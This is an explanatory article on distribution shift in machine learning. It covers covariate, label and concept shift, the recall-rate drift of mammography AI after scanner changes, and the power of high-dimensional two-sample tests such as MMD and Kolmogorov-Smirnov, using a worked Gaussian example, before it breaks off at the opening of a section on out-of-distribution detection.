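# Distribution shift in high dimensions: detecting it, generalising under it, and what the theory guarantees

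## Kinds of distribution shift and what unlabelled data can reveal

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model was trained on and the data it is used on. Most standard learning theory assumes that training and test examples are drawn independently from the same probability distribution, so low training error predicts low test error. In practice, hospitals buy new scanners, spammers change their wording, and models built in one country are used in another. Researchers study these changes under several names, including dataset shift, domain adaptation and out-of-distribution generalisation. The problem is harder when each input is an image or document with thousands or millions of measurements, because no sample comes close to covering the inputs that might occur.

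A study of breast screening in England shows how a shift can affect a model that had passed its tests. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) first ran Google's mammography system on the 2015 and 2016 records of 115,973 women at five National Health Service screening services. The system caught 54% of cancers, compared with 44% for the first human reader, at nearly the same rate of false alarms. The team then connected it to two London services between November 2023 and February 2024, where it read 9,266 cases without influencing anyone's care. The system recommends recalling a woman for further examination when its score for her case passes a threshold, which the team had set on the old data. After about two weeks it was recommending recall for 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other,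 while the human first readers were recalling 3.8% and 5.3%.

The system could still tell cancer from healthy tissue as well as before. Its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen cancer scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy case, was 0.98 on both the old data and in deployment. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so if every score rises by the same amount, AUC stays the same but a fixed threshold flags many more healthy women. Kelly and colleagues attribute the change to the eight years between the two sets of data, during which the services had bought new machines, the human readers had come to recall fewer healthy women, and the mix of cases had changed. The study could not determine how much each factor contributed, but its older data suggest that the machines mattered, since the system recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer Hologic model and 6.3% of those imaged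 on its predecessor.

A software upgrade to an existing machine can be enough to cause distribution shift. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings That May Affect the Output* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) cites an upgrade whose effect was hardly visible to the eye but which led an AI reader to recall about four times as many cases. The audit covered 498 British mammography systems of seven models and found between two and seven versions of the workstation software in use for each model within fourteen months.

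### Source, target and risk

The *source* is the distribution P that supplied the labelled training data, and the *target* is the distribution Q on which people use the model. Both are distributions over pairs (x, y), an input and its label. A loss function ℓ puts a cost on predicting f(x) when the truth is y, and the *risk* of a predictor f is its average loss:

R_P(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)] for pairs drawn from P, and R_Q(f) likewise for pairs drawn from Q.

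If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, risk is the error rate. The average loss on a finite sample is the *empirical risk*. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, writes the target risk as the source risk plus a term for the change in distribution, R_Q(f) = R_P(f) + Δ. Classical theory bounds the gap between empirical risk and R_P(f), but not Δ.

How well it bounds even that gap depends on the *hypothesis class* H, the set of predictors the learner can choose from. A richer class can fit more patterns, including accidental ones. The usual measure of richness for two-way classification is the *VC dimension* (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis), the size of the largest set of points that predictors in H can label in every possible way. Straight lines in the plane can separate three suitably placed points under all eight labellings, but no four points under all sixteen,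 so their VC dimension is 3. For linear classifiers with d inputs, it is d + 1. The VC dimension does not always reflect the number of adjustable parameters. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) mentions a class of sine waves that has infinite VC dimension although its only parameter is the frequency.

For a class of VC dimension V and m independent labelled examples, they quote a bound that holds for every h in H at once, with probability at least 1 − η:

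R_P(h) ≤ empirical risk of h + √[ (4/m) · (V ln(2em/V) + ln(4/η)) ]

Linear classifiers with 1,000 inputs have V = 1,001. At 95% confidence and m = 10,000, the square root is 1.27, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1. With a million examples it falls to 0.19. The bound allows for the worst possible distribution, and trained classifiers usually do far better. But the bound and this better performance both concern error on P, and no amount of source data extends them to Q.

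### Covariate, label and concept shift

Any distribution over pairs factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x) = P(y) P(x|y)

The common kinds of shift correspond to holding one of these factors fixed while another moves.

Under *covariate shift* the inputs change, P(x) ≠ Q(x), but the rule linking inputs to labels, P(y|x), does not. Redko and colleagues give the example of a spam filter trained on a user's office mailbox and then used at home. Private messages were rare in the training data and are now common, so the filter may well mark them as spam. The example assumes that the user would label the same message the same way in both places, which may not hold for a trade newsletter that is welcome at work but a nuisance at home.

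*Label shift* is a change in the class frequencies P(y) while P(x|y), the distribution of inputs within each class, stays the same. Influenza is a rough example, because more of a doctor's patients have it in January than in July, but the symptoms are much the same. Suppose that 90% of patients with flu have a fever and 10% of other patients do. If 1% of patients have flu in July, a feverish patient has it with probability 0.009/(0.009 + 0.099), or about 8%. If 20% have it in January, the probability is 0.18/(0.18 + 0.08), or about 69%. P(y|x) changes a lot even though the disease does not. Label shift and covariate shift are therefore competing assumptions, and a correction designed for one can do harm under the other. Someone who assumed covariate shift here would keep telling feverish patients in January that they had an 8% chance of flu.

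In *concept shift*, the rule P(y|x) changes. A house with the same floor area on the same street sells for more after a boom than before it, so a model trained on prices from before the boom becomes inaccurate even if the same houses come to market.

Real cases rarely involve only one kind of shift. In the London study, a new machine gives different pixel values for the same breast, which changes P(x|y) in both classes. A different case mix changes P(y). A cancer enters the short-term record only if the readers recall the woman, so readers who recall fewer women may also change the recorded P(y|x). Zhao warns that the most common mistake is to name the kind of shift without checking whether the part that should be stable is stable.

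### Changed, worse, repairable

People tend to conflate three questions that need different evidence: whether the distribution has changed, whether the model has got worse, and whether anyone can repair it.

A statistical test that compares two samples of unlabelled inputs can establish a change in P(x), but often a cruder signal is enough. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* compares the weeks before and after each health system's first case of COVID-19. The share of patients for whom a sepsis model raised an alert rose from 9% to 21%, and the daily number of alerts rose by 43% although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. These figures show that something had changed, but not whether the model had got worse. The new patients may have resembled sepsis cases without having sepsis, or they may really have been that ill.

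A model gets worse when R_Q(f) exceeds R_P(f), so whether it has got worse depends on the loss. The London system ordered its scores as well as ever, but its decisions at the old threshold were much worse. The house prices show that a model can also get worse without any visible change in the inputs. A monitor that tracks only P(x) would raise no alarm at any point in the boom.

To correct the excess recalls, the London team raised the threshold, aiming for a recall rate no more than two percentage points above that of the first reader. The rates fell to 6.7% and 10%, against 4.7% for human readers in both services, so one service just met the aim and the other missed it. In a Swiss study, *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial system on 22,673 mammograms from three kinds of machine. At the same threshold, it flagged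 23.5% of the images from a Siemens device and 5.0% of those from a Philips device. Monitoring for excess recalls would have raised no concern about the Philips device, but the system missed 12 of the 33 cancers that radiologists had found there. With a threshold chosen for that device, it still missed 8. The sample is small, and Blum and colleagues used labels to choose the thresholds and tested them on the same data, which if anything makes the repair look better than it was. Changing the threshold doesn't change how the model ranks images, so a model that ranks them poorly needs new training data or should be withdrawn.

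### Two targets that look the same

Of these questions, whether the model has got worse is the one that matters most to the people using it, and unlabelled target data cannot settle it unaided. Take any fixed two-way classifier f, any source data, and any set of target inputs. Now consider two possible targets:

- Target A: y = f(x) for every target input, so the error of f is 0.
- Target B: y = 1 − f(x) for every target input, so the error of f is 1.

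Cases A and B have the same source data and the same target inputs. Any procedure that uses only these must give the same error estimate for both, so its estimate will be wrong by at least one half in one of them, even with more data of the same kind.

Target B reverses the labels even of inputs that look exactly like the training examples, which covariate shift forbids. The missing information therefore has to come from an assumption about how source and target are related. Covariate shift is one such assumption, but it lets the source data determine labels only for inputs that occur in the source. To construct a version of the argument that satisfies covariate shift, Zhao takes a region A of inputs that never occurs in the source but does occur in the target, such as images from a scanner that nobody used in training, and flips the labels only there. The targets with and without the flip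 both agree with everything the source could reveal, but the errors of f on them can still differ by as much as Q(A), the share of target inputs that fall in A. Redko and colleagues list five published impossibility theorems of this kind, all of which assume covariate shift and some of which assume much more.

Outside knowledge can fill the gap, sometimes with little effort. After two weeks the London team had no outcomes, so it used the recall rate, which was a good stand-in because breast cancer is rare. In the older data, 1.7% of women had a cancer that came to light within 39 months. The unlabelled scores gave a recall rate of 11.3%. If the share of women with cancer was similar in 2023, the system must have been wrong about at least roughly 9.6% of all women screened. Nobody could set a comparable upper limit on the share of patients with sepsis for the sepsis model, because the pandemic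 could have changed how common the illness was.

### High dimension, and a running example

"High-dimensional" has three meanings in this field, and results that hold under one can fail under another.

In the simplest sense, data are high-dimensional when each input has many coordinates. Google's mammography system rejects images smaller than 3,000 by 2,000 pixels and uses four views per woman, so one case contains at least 24 million numbers.

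Data with many coordinates may have few *intrinsic* dimensions. Photographs of a vase on a turntable contain millions of pixels, but a single number, the turntable's angle, determines the whole picture, so the photographs trace out a curve in the space of all images. Methods that exploit such structure may need far less data than the number of pixels suggests.

Finally, the dimension may be comparable to the sample size. In the usual textbook setting, the dimension stays fixed as the sample grows, and averages converge. They don't when the dimension grows along with the sample. For example, if we draw 2,000 points from a 1,000-dimensional Gaussian whose true variance is 1 in every direction, the sample variance will range from about 0.09 to about 2.9, depending on the direction.

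We will use one numerical example to compare methods. The source inputs follow P = N(0, I), a Gaussian in d = 1,000 dimensions with independent coordinates of mean 0 and variance 1. The target inputs follow Q = N(δ, I), where each coordinate of δ equals 0.1, so every mean moves by a tenth of a standard deviation. The squared length of δ is 1,000 × 0.01 = 10, so its length is about 3.16.

In a single coordinate, the best possible guess at whether a value came from P or Q, given equal odds, is right only 52% of the time. Someone who knew δ could combine all the coordinates and guess correctly 94% of the time, because the two distributions lie 3.16 standard deviations apart along the direction of δ. For someone who doesn't know the direction, distances between points are little help. The squared distance averages 2,000 between two source points and 2,010 between a source point and a target point,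 but it varies from pair to pair with a standard deviation of about 89.

The example specifies how the inputs are distributed but not the labels. The inputs alone still rule out label shift with finitely many classes, all of them present in the source. Under such a shift, the input distribution within each class stays the same and only the class frequencies change. The *density ratio* w(x) = q(x)/p(x), which measures how much likelier an input is under the target than under the source, can then never exceed the largest factor by which any class has become more frequent. Here w(x) = exp(δ·x − 5), which grows without limit, so no change in class frequencies could have turned P into Q.

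We cannot distinguish covariate shift from concept shift using the inputs alone. Suppose that y = β·x plus noise of variance σ² in both the source domain P and the target domain Q, and that a linear model has learned β exactly. Its mean squared error is σ² in both domains, so the shift does no harm. If the sign of β is instead reversed in the target, where the inputs have mean δ and identity covariance, the model's mean squared error there becomes σ² + 4(‖β‖² + (β·δ)²), even though the inputs are the same as before.

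## Testing whether two high-dimensional samples differ

Unlabelled inputs can show whether the input distribution has changed, though not whether a model has got worse. The two-sample problem is to decide whether n source inputs and m target inputs came from the same distribution. Good tests for a single measurement, such as age or blood pressure, have existed since the 1930s. When each input has thousands of coordinates, some tests need ten or even a hundred times as much data as others to detect the same shift, and the best test depends on where the shift lies.

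### False alarms and power

The *null hypothesis* is that nothing has changed, so P(x) = Q(x). A test reduces the two samples to one number, the test statistic, and reports a difference if that number is large enough. Its *false-alarm rate* is the probability that it reports a difference when the null hypothesis is true, and analysts usually fix this at 5%. Its *power* is the probability that it reports a difference when there is one, which depends on the sample sizes and on how P and Q differ. A test that ignores the data and reports a difference whenever a twenty-sided die lands on 1 has a false-alarm rate of 5%, but its power against every shift is also 5%. When a test reports no difference, that is good evidence only against shifts it has high power to detect.

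A permutation test finds the threshold by shuffling. If the null hypothesis is true, only chance put one input in the source sample and another in the target sample. The analyst pools all n + m inputs, deals them out again at random into groups of n and m, recomputes the statistic, and repeats this B times. The *p-value* is

p = (1 + number of shuffles whose statistic is at least as large as the original) / (B + 1)

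and the test reports a difference if p is at most 0.05. With 999 shuffles, of which 12 equal or exceed the original, p = 0.013. Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Framework for Dataset Shift Diagnostics*, prove that this procedure keeps the false-alarm rate at or below its nominal level. The proof works for any number of dimensions and any statistic, provided the analyst settled on the statistic without using the data being shuffled.

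A permutation test requires independent inputs. If the target sample contains 100 women with four mammograms each, shuffling single images scatters each woman's images across both groups. The shuffled groups are then more alike than two real groups of women would be, so false alarms become too frequent. The analyst has to keep each woman's images together when shuffling. Video frames and hourly readings from the same patient cause the same problem.

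### Three tests

*Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) compares similarities. It needs a kernel, a function k(a, b) that measures how alike two inputs are, and the usual choice is the Gaussian kernel k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖²/γ²). This equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the bandwidth γ. If X and X′ are independent source inputs, and Y and Y′ independent target inputs, then

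MMD² = E[k(X, X′)] + E[k(Y, Y′)] − 2 E[k(X, Y)].

MMD² is the average similarity within the source, plus that within the target, minus twice the average similarity across the two. If P = Q, the three averages are equal and MMD² is 0. If the kernel is *characteristic*, as the Gaussian kernel is, MMD² is 0 only when P = Q (Chwialkowski, Ramdas and colleagues, 2015, *Fast Two-Sample Testing with Analytic Representations of Probability Measures*).

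To estimate MMD² from samples of sizes n and m, we replace each expectation with an average over pairs:

MMD²ᵤ = [1/(n(n−1))] Σ_{i≠j} k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + [1/(m(m−1))] Σ_{i≠j} k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − [2/(nm)] Σ_{i,j} k(xᵢ, yⱼ)

The first two sums leave out the similarity of each input to itself, which is always 1 and would push the estimate up. Without those terms the estimator is unbiased, so its average over repeated samples is MMD², and it can be slightly negative when P = Q. A permutation test then gives the p-value. Most people choose the bandwidth γ by the *median heuristic*, which sets it to the median distance between pairs of inputs. Computation time grows with the square of the sample size, as Song and Chen (2021) point out in *A Fast and Effective Large-Scale Two-Sample Test Based on Kernels*. With 10,000 inputs in each sample, there are about 200 million pairs.

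A *classifier two-sample test* checks whether a classifier can tell source inputs from target inputs. The analyst splits both samples in half, trains the classifier on one half of each, and measures its accuracy on the rest. If P = Q and the samples are the same size, no classifier can do better than 50% except by luck, so the number of correct predictions among N held-out inputs follows a binomial distribution with probability one half. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) uses a nearest-neighbour classifier in this way but gets the p-value by shuffling the source and target labels. Held-out accuracy also indicates how large the shift is. If the classifier's true accuracy is a, then some set of inputs has probabilities under P and Q that differ by at least 2a − 1. Instead of using accuracy, Maia Polo and colleagues convert the classifier's probabilities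 into an estimate of the density ratio and average its logarithm over the held-out target inputs.

The simplest approach tests one coordinate at a time. The *Kolmogorov-Smirnov* (KS) statistic is the largest gap between the two samples in the share of values below any given point. If the distributions were the same, testing 1,000 coordinates at the 5% level would produce about 50 false alarms, so the *Bonferroni correction* reports a difference only if the smallest p-value is below 0.05/1,000. The probability of any false alarm is then at most 1,000 × 0.05/1,000 = 5%, however the coordinates depend on one another. But the method cannot detect a change that leaves each coordinate's distribution the same. For example, if two coordinates are independent standard Gaussians in the source and exact copies of each other in the target, each can still be a standard Gaussian on its own, and the KS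 tests then miss the change.

### How many samples the running example needs

In the running example, P = N(0, I) and Q = N(δ, I) in d = 1,000 dimensions, with ‖δ‖² = 10. Take n inputs from each side and use the squared distance between the two sample means as the test statistic. Each coordinate of the difference x̄ − ȳ has variance 2/n, so we rescale and consider

S = (n/2) ‖x̄ − ȳ‖².

Without a shift, S is a sum of d squared standard Gaussians, with mean d and variance 2d. With the shift, its mean is d + λ and its variance 2d + 4λ, where λ = n‖δ‖²/2 = 5n. Since d is large, S is close to Gaussian in both cases. A 5% false-alarm rate puts the threshold at d + 1.645√(2d). For 80% power, the mean of S under the shift must lie 0.842 standard deviations above the threshold, which gives

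λ ≥ 1.645 √(2d) + 0.842 √(2d + 4λ).

For d = 1,000, the first term on the right is 73.6. At n = 24 the left side is 120 and the right side is 115.5, so 24 inputs per sample are enough. At n = 23 the left side is 115, which is just short. The sample means of 24 inputs are very poor estimates of the true means, since the noise in ‖x̄ − ȳ‖² averages 2,000/24, or about 83, compared with a signal of 10. But the noise is spread over so many coordinates that its total is predictable to within about 4, so an excess of 10 is detectable.

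If the same total shift is spread over a million dimensions, each mean moves by about 0.003 standard deviations. The first term becomes 2,326, and the inequality holds once n reaches about 700. As long as the shift is small relative to the accumulated noise, the required sample size is roughly 7√d/‖δ‖², so multiplying the number of dimensions by a thousand multiplies the required sample size by about thirty.

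Someone who knows the direction of δ can project every input onto it and ignore the rest. The projected means differ by √10 = 3.16, with a standard error of √(2/n). The test then needs 3.16 √(n/2) ≥ 1.645 + 0.842, or n ≥ 1.24, so two inputs from each sample are enough in any number of dimensions. In this example, higher dimension makes the shift harder to detect only when the direction of δ is unknown.

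Other tests have very different requirements for detecting the same shift. The table is for known variances. In its last column, the whole shift of 3.16 standard deviations is in one coordinate, and the analyst does not know which.

| Test (5% false alarms, 80% power) | Inputs a side, shift spread evenly | Inputs a side, shift in one unknown coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Projection onto the known direction | 2 | does not apply |
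| Squared distance between means | 24 | 24 |
| Classifier that picks the nearer training mean | about 50 | about 50 |
| Test of each coordinate's mean, with Bonferroni | about 250 | 5 |

The classifier test needs twice as much data as the squared-distance test because it uses half of its data for training. After training on 25 inputs from each sample, the classifier is right about 70% of the time, compared with the 94% possible when δ is known. If only 24 inputs from each sample are available, the test detects the shift about a third of the time.

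The coordinate tests need ten times as many inputs when the shift is spread thinly across many coordinates, and a fifth as many when it is concentrated in a few. KS tests need somewhat more inputs than these figures because they use only the order of the values. With fewer than nine inputs in each sample, a KS test cannot produce a p-value as low as 0.00005, even if the two samples do not overlap.

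### Why MMD loses power as the dimension grows

For a bounded kernel, the error in estimating MMD² is at most of order 1/√n, whatever the dimension. An MMD test can still lose power in high dimensions, because it has to tell MMD² apart from 0, and this becomes difficult if MMD² shrinks. *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues, 2014) traces the once-common belief that MMD escapes the dimension problem partly to this error bound.

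With the median bandwidth, the average similarity in the running example is about 0.368 within each domain and 0.366 across the two, so MMD² is about 0.0037. In a million dimensions, with the same total shift, it is about 0.0000037. The noise in the estimate also shrinks, but more slowly. With 24 inputs from each domain and no shift, its standard deviation is about 0.0014 in a thousand dimensions and 0.00004 in a million. MMD² therefore falls from 2.7 standard deviations to less than a tenth of one, and power drops from about 80% to about 6%, hardly better than rolling the die.

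Simulations had supported the belief because the shift in them often grew with the dimension. Suppose Q's mean is (1, 0, …, 0) in one study and (1, 1, …, 1) in another. In the second study, every added dimension brings more evidence. If each coordinate in the running example kept its shift of 0.1 as d rose to a million, ‖δ‖² would be 10,000 and one input from each distribution would be enough to detect the shift. Reddi and colleagues propose holding the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence fixed for a fair comparison. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the density ratio and measures how much evidence each input carries about which distribution it came from. For Gaussians with identity covariance it equals ‖δ‖²/2, which is 5 in the running example. When they held it fixed, the power of MMD fell with dimension at every bandwidth they tried.

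Choosing the bandwidth by the median heuristic gave the highest power for Gaussian data with a Gaussian kernel. For Laplace distributions with a Laplace kernel, it made MMD² shrink exponentially in the dimension d, whereas with a larger bandwidth MMD² shrank only polynomially.

*Adaptivity and Computation-Statistics Tradeoffs* (Ramdas, Reddi and colleagues, 2015) shows that when P and Q differ only in their means, MMD with a Gaussian kernel has asymptotically the same power as the squared distance between sample means, so it also needs about 24 inputs from each distribution in the running example. The theorem assumes well-behaved covariances and a bandwidth asymptotically larger than the one the median heuristic gives. For the median bandwidth itself, the result is a conjecture supported by the paper's simulations. MMD can also detect changes that don't affect the means, such as a change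 in variance, against which the squared distance has no useful power.

Ramdas and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound. For Gaussians with equal variance in every direction, no test with the same false-alarm rate can have higher power against every mean shift of a given length. The growth with √d therefore comes from not knowing the shift's direction, and no other statistic can remove it. A test can still have higher power for some directions by having lower power for others, as the coordinate tests do when the shift is in a single coordinate.

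Faster versions of MMD can require much more data. A linear-time version uses each input in only one comparison instead of in all pairs. Ramdas, Reddi and colleagues (2014) give a formula for its power in *On the High-dimensional Power of Linear-time Kernel Two-Sample Testing*, and by that formula the running example needs about 500 inputs a side. Averaging over blocks of inputs is a compromise. Song and Chen's block test took 0.27 seconds for 10,000 inputs a side in 100 dimensions, against 4.4 seconds for an earlier block version of MMD. It matched the earlier tests on a shift in means and beat them on a change in variance, because it keeps the similarities within each sample separate instead of adding them together.

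All these figures concern shifts in the mean of a Gaussian, which are among the easiest to detect. *Kernel Embeddings and the Separation of Measure Phenomenon* (2025) attributes the general difficulty to the many ways two high-dimensional distributions can differ, which leave an analyst with no guide to which statistic to use. In the worst case, the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the dimension. Let P be uniform over all strings of d bits, and let Q be uniform over half of them, chosen at random and unknown to the analyst. The two distributions are far apart, since half of the strings in P never occur in Q. But as long as no string repeats, a sample from either one is a list of distinct random strings. As in the birthday problem, repeats become likely only after about 2^(d/2) draws, which is about 10¹⁵ for d = 100 and about 10¹⁵⁰ for d = 1,000. MMD with a characteristic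 kernel would detect the difference given enough data, but the amount required is too large to collect.

### Testing on learned features

A practical test has to assume something about the kind of shift that will occur. One way to do this is to reduce each input to a few features and compare those. *A More Powerful Two-Sample Test in High Dimensions using Random Projection* (Lopes, Jacob and Wainwright, 2011) describes the trade-off. Reducing the dimension lowers the accumulated noise but also moves the two distributions closer together. In the running example, a projection onto 32 random directions keeps on average 32/1,000 of ‖δ‖², which leaves 0.32. The squared-distance test then needs about 160 inputs a side instead of 24. Random projection does better when the coordinates are strongly correlated, the case for which Lopes and colleagues designed their test. Features that line up with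 the shift can reduce the number of inputs needed towards two a side.

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, tested which features work best on images. They used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, and CIFAR-10, small colour photographs of ten kinds of object and animal with 3,072 numbers each. They left the training data alone and altered the test images in one of several ways:

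- Gaussian noise at three strengths
- rotation, shifting and zooming at three strengths
- adversarial changes, which are small alterations computed to mislead a classifier
- removal of some or all images of one class
- combinations, such as keeping only class 0 and also rotating, shifting and zooming the images

Most alterations affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the relevant images. The tests used between 10 and 10,000 target images and a 5% false-alarm rate, and everything was repeated on five random splits of the data.

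Some features came from principal components, the directions in which the training images vary most. Others came from autoencoders, networks that compress an image and reconstruct it, which were either trained or left with random weights. All these methods reduced an image to 32 numbers. The remaining features came from an ordinary image classifier trained on the source data, whose *softmax outputs* are the probabilities it assigns to the ten classes. The table gives the share of simulated shifts that some of these methods detected, averaged over all kinds of shift.

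| Features and test | 10 target images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax outputs, KS with Bonferroni | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Raw pixels, KS with Bonferroni | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Principal components, KS with Bonferroni | 11% | 36% | 54% | 63% |
| Untrained autoencoder, KS with Bonferroni | 12% | 33% | 56% | 77% |
| Untrained autoencoder, MMD | 20% | 43% | 61% | not run |
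| Softmax outputs, MMD | 16% | 35% | 50% | not run |
| Raw pixels, MMD | 14% | 28% | 55% | not run |
| Classifier's predicted class, chi-squared test | 3% | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Source-against-target classifier, binomial test | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

KS tests on softmax outputs performed best overall, which surprised Rabanser and colleagues because they had expected the Bonferroni correction to weaken detection more than it did. An earlier theorem justified using a classifier's predictions only under label shift (where they can also recover the new class frequencies), but the method also worked for many of the other shifts. One likely reason is that the classifier has already learned which features of an image matter and reduces them to ten numbers, so the Bonferroni threshold is 0.005 instead of about 0.00002 for the raw pixels of CIFAR-10. Much of the information is in the confidence of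 the predictions, since detection at 1,000 images fell from 70% to 46% when the team kept only the predicted class and compared class counts with a chi-squared test.

The advantage does not extend to every test. With MMD, the softmax outputs did worse than an untrained autoencoder at every sample size. The classifier trained to separate source from target did very badly with few images but caught up with more, which is expected because the method uses half its data for training.

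The averages hide large differences between shifts. With softmax outputs and KS tests, 20 images were enough to detect every shift that left only class 0 and also rotated, translated or zoomed images. Removing images of one class was much harder to detect, with a detection rate of 7% for 100 images and 70% for 10,000. The rate for the weakest noise never exceeded 10%. With 100 target images, the method also detected more of the shifts that affected every image (64%) than of those that affected a tenth of the images (25%). Each kind of shift was tested in only about 30 runs (two datasets, three fractions and five splits), so small differences between methods mean little.

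Rabanser and colleagues also ran the tests on the original MNIST training and test sets, which they had assumed to come from the same distribution. The tests detected a difference. Many of the most unusual test images were sixes, and the sixes in the training set leaned slightly to the right. A pixel-by-pixel comparison of the two sets of sixes gave a smallest p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, against a Bonferroni threshold of about 6 × 10⁻⁵. The researchers singled out the sixes after looking at the data, which inflates the evidence, but even a further correction for ten digits would leave the p-value far below the threshold. A person reading the digits would hardly notice the difference. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) observes that much of the research on detecting shifts does not examine whether they change a model's performance.

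A recent reproduction suggests that which shifts are hardest to detect depends on the features used. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) repeated parts of the experiment with coordinate-wise KS tests, KS tests on projections, and MMD. When only a small share of the images had changed, adversarial alterations were the hardest single kind of shift to detect. Rabanser and colleagues had found them fairly easy to detect with softmax outputs (83% with 1,000 images), but not with an untrained autoencoder and MMD (40%). Adversarial changes are designed to alter a classifier's output while barely changing the image, so it makes sense that they are easier to detect in the output.

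Implementation details may also affect a test's speed and the share of shifted batches it detects. For this reason, *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) runs the same statistical tests from several monitoring libraries on satellite and aerial images.

### Features trained for the test

Rabanser and colleagues took their best features from a network trained for another purpose. An alternative is to train the features to separate the two samples. *Neural Wasserstein Two-Sample Tests* (2026) describes the best-known version, which Liu and colleagues published in 2020. The analyst splits the data and uses the first part to train a neural network that defines a kernel, so that two inputs count as similar when the network maps them to similar features. The analyst then uses the second part to estimate the MMD and compute a permutation p-value.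 The split is essential because a flexible network can find some difference between any two finite samples. A test on the training data would raise false alarms far too often, because the network would have been trained to separate the original samples but not the shuffled ones they are compared with.

Training the kernel helps if adapting to the shift adds more power than the test loses from having less data. *Doubly Robust Deep Kernel Tests for Structured Outcomes* (2026) reports such a gain in testing whether two interventions, such as two treatments, lead to the same distribution of outcomes when the outcomes are complex objects. The kernel is trained to maximise an estimate of the test's power, with separate samples for learning and testing. Power was substantially higher than with fixed kernels or kernels with only an optimised bandwidth, and the false-alarm rate stayed close to nominal.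 Unlike in monitoring a deployed model, the method also has to correct for who received which intervention.

Simpler statistics can use learned features too. *Towards Visually Explaining Statistical Tests with Applications in Biomedical Imaging* (2026) compares the average feature vectors of two groups of images. It computes the features once and then shuffles only the group labels, so a thousand permutations do not require rerunning the network.

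*Low-Rank Thinning* (2025) claims the first finite-sample power guarantees for tests with trained deep kernels. Its method compresses both samples before computing MMD. The test is guaranteed a chosen level of power whenever the MMD between P and Q under the trained kernel exceeds a certain multiple of a rate that depends on the kernel and the sample sizes. The guarantee does not apply if training produces a kernel that barely distinguishes P from Q, and it does not ensure that training will find a kernel that detects the difference.

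A p-value also does not show what changed. Springer and Laio (2026), in *Unsupervised Domain Shift Detection with Interpretable Subspace Attribution*, look for regions where one sample is denser than the other, then for the small group of features in which the imbalance is strongest. They applied this method to electrocardiograms, each described by 782 features, from groups of healthy people matched for age and sex but recorded with different mixtures of devices. It detected the effect of the devices and identified features associated with it. Such a list is more useful to a hospital that has just replaced a machine than knowing only that the data have changed.

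### Shifts that the features discard

Any reduction in dimension maps many different inputs to the same features, so a shift can change the distribution of the inputs without changing that of the features. A test on those features then has no more power than its false-alarm rate, however much data is collected. In the running example, every coordinate's mean moves by the same amount, so the feature x₁ − x₂ has the same distribution in source and target. The same is true of any weighted sum of coordinates whose weights add up to zero, and 999 of 1,000 perpendicular directions can be chosen to give sums of this kind.

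A test can miss a difference between two distributions even when the features it compares seem rich. One fast test compares the averages of sines and cosines of the data at a few random frequencies. Chwialkowski and colleagues prove that, for any fixed number of frequencies, there are infinitely many distributions that this test will almost always fail to tell apart from one another. Smoothing the averages before comparing them fixes this in theory, but small differences can still take a lot of data to detect.

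Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that someone could construct a shift their features would miss, but speculate that such shifts are very unlikely unless an adversary designs them. Their experiments give this some support, since the softmax outputs responded to many kinds of shift. But a classifier discards information that did not help it on the source data, so a test on its outputs could miss even an ordinary change of equipment. For example, a new scanner might lower a model's scores for some cancers and raise them for an equal number of healthy women, so that the two groups swap scores. The model would miss more cancers, but a test on the scores would not detect the change because their overall distribution would stay the same. A test on the pixels, or on features from a network trained for a different task, might detect it.

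Testing several sets of features at once is a precaution that requires few extra inputs. With two tests, the Bonferroni correction allows each a false-alarm rate of 2.5%, which raises the number of inputs the squared-distance test needs in the running example from about 24 in each sample to about 26.

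## Judging whether a single input is out of distribution

All these tests need a batch of target inputs. A mammography system that receives an image from an unfamiliar machine must decide from that image alone whether to read it or pass the case to a person. *Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection* is the task of making this decision one input at a time. The detector computes a score for how normal the input looks and rejects it if the score falls below a threshold. With only one input, noise cannot average out as it does in a batch.

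Whether a classifier should reject an unusual input depends on what has changed. A classifier of cats and dogs should reject a photograph of an elephant, because neither label is correct. Researchers call this kind of change a *semantic shift*. A blurred photograph of a dog is also out of distribution, but "dog" is still the right answer, and most users would rather have it than a refusal.

### Two measures of success

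Researchers evaluate a detector on a mixture of normal inputs and outliers, which usually come from another dataset. *AUROC* is the probability that a randomly chosen outlier scores as more anomalous than a randomly chosen normal input, with ties counting as half. It is the same measure as the AUC in the mammography studies, with outliers in place of cancers. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

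The *false-positive rate at 95% recall* (FPR95) is the share of outliers a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of normal inputs. A false positive here is an outlier accepted as normal. FPR95 can be high even when the AUROC is good. For example, if the scores of normal inputs and outliers are both Gaussian with equal spread, a detector with an AUROC of 0.90 has an FPR95 of 43%.

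### The standard scores

The standard scores date from between 1994 and 2020, and newer methods still build on them.

A classifier with K classes computes K numbers f₁, …, f_K, called *logits*, and turns them into probabilities p_c = exp(f_c)/Σₖ exp(fₖ). In 2016 Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed using the largest probability, the *maximum softmax probability*, as the score, assuming that it would be lower for unfamiliar inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that this score is still competitive on newer benchmarks.

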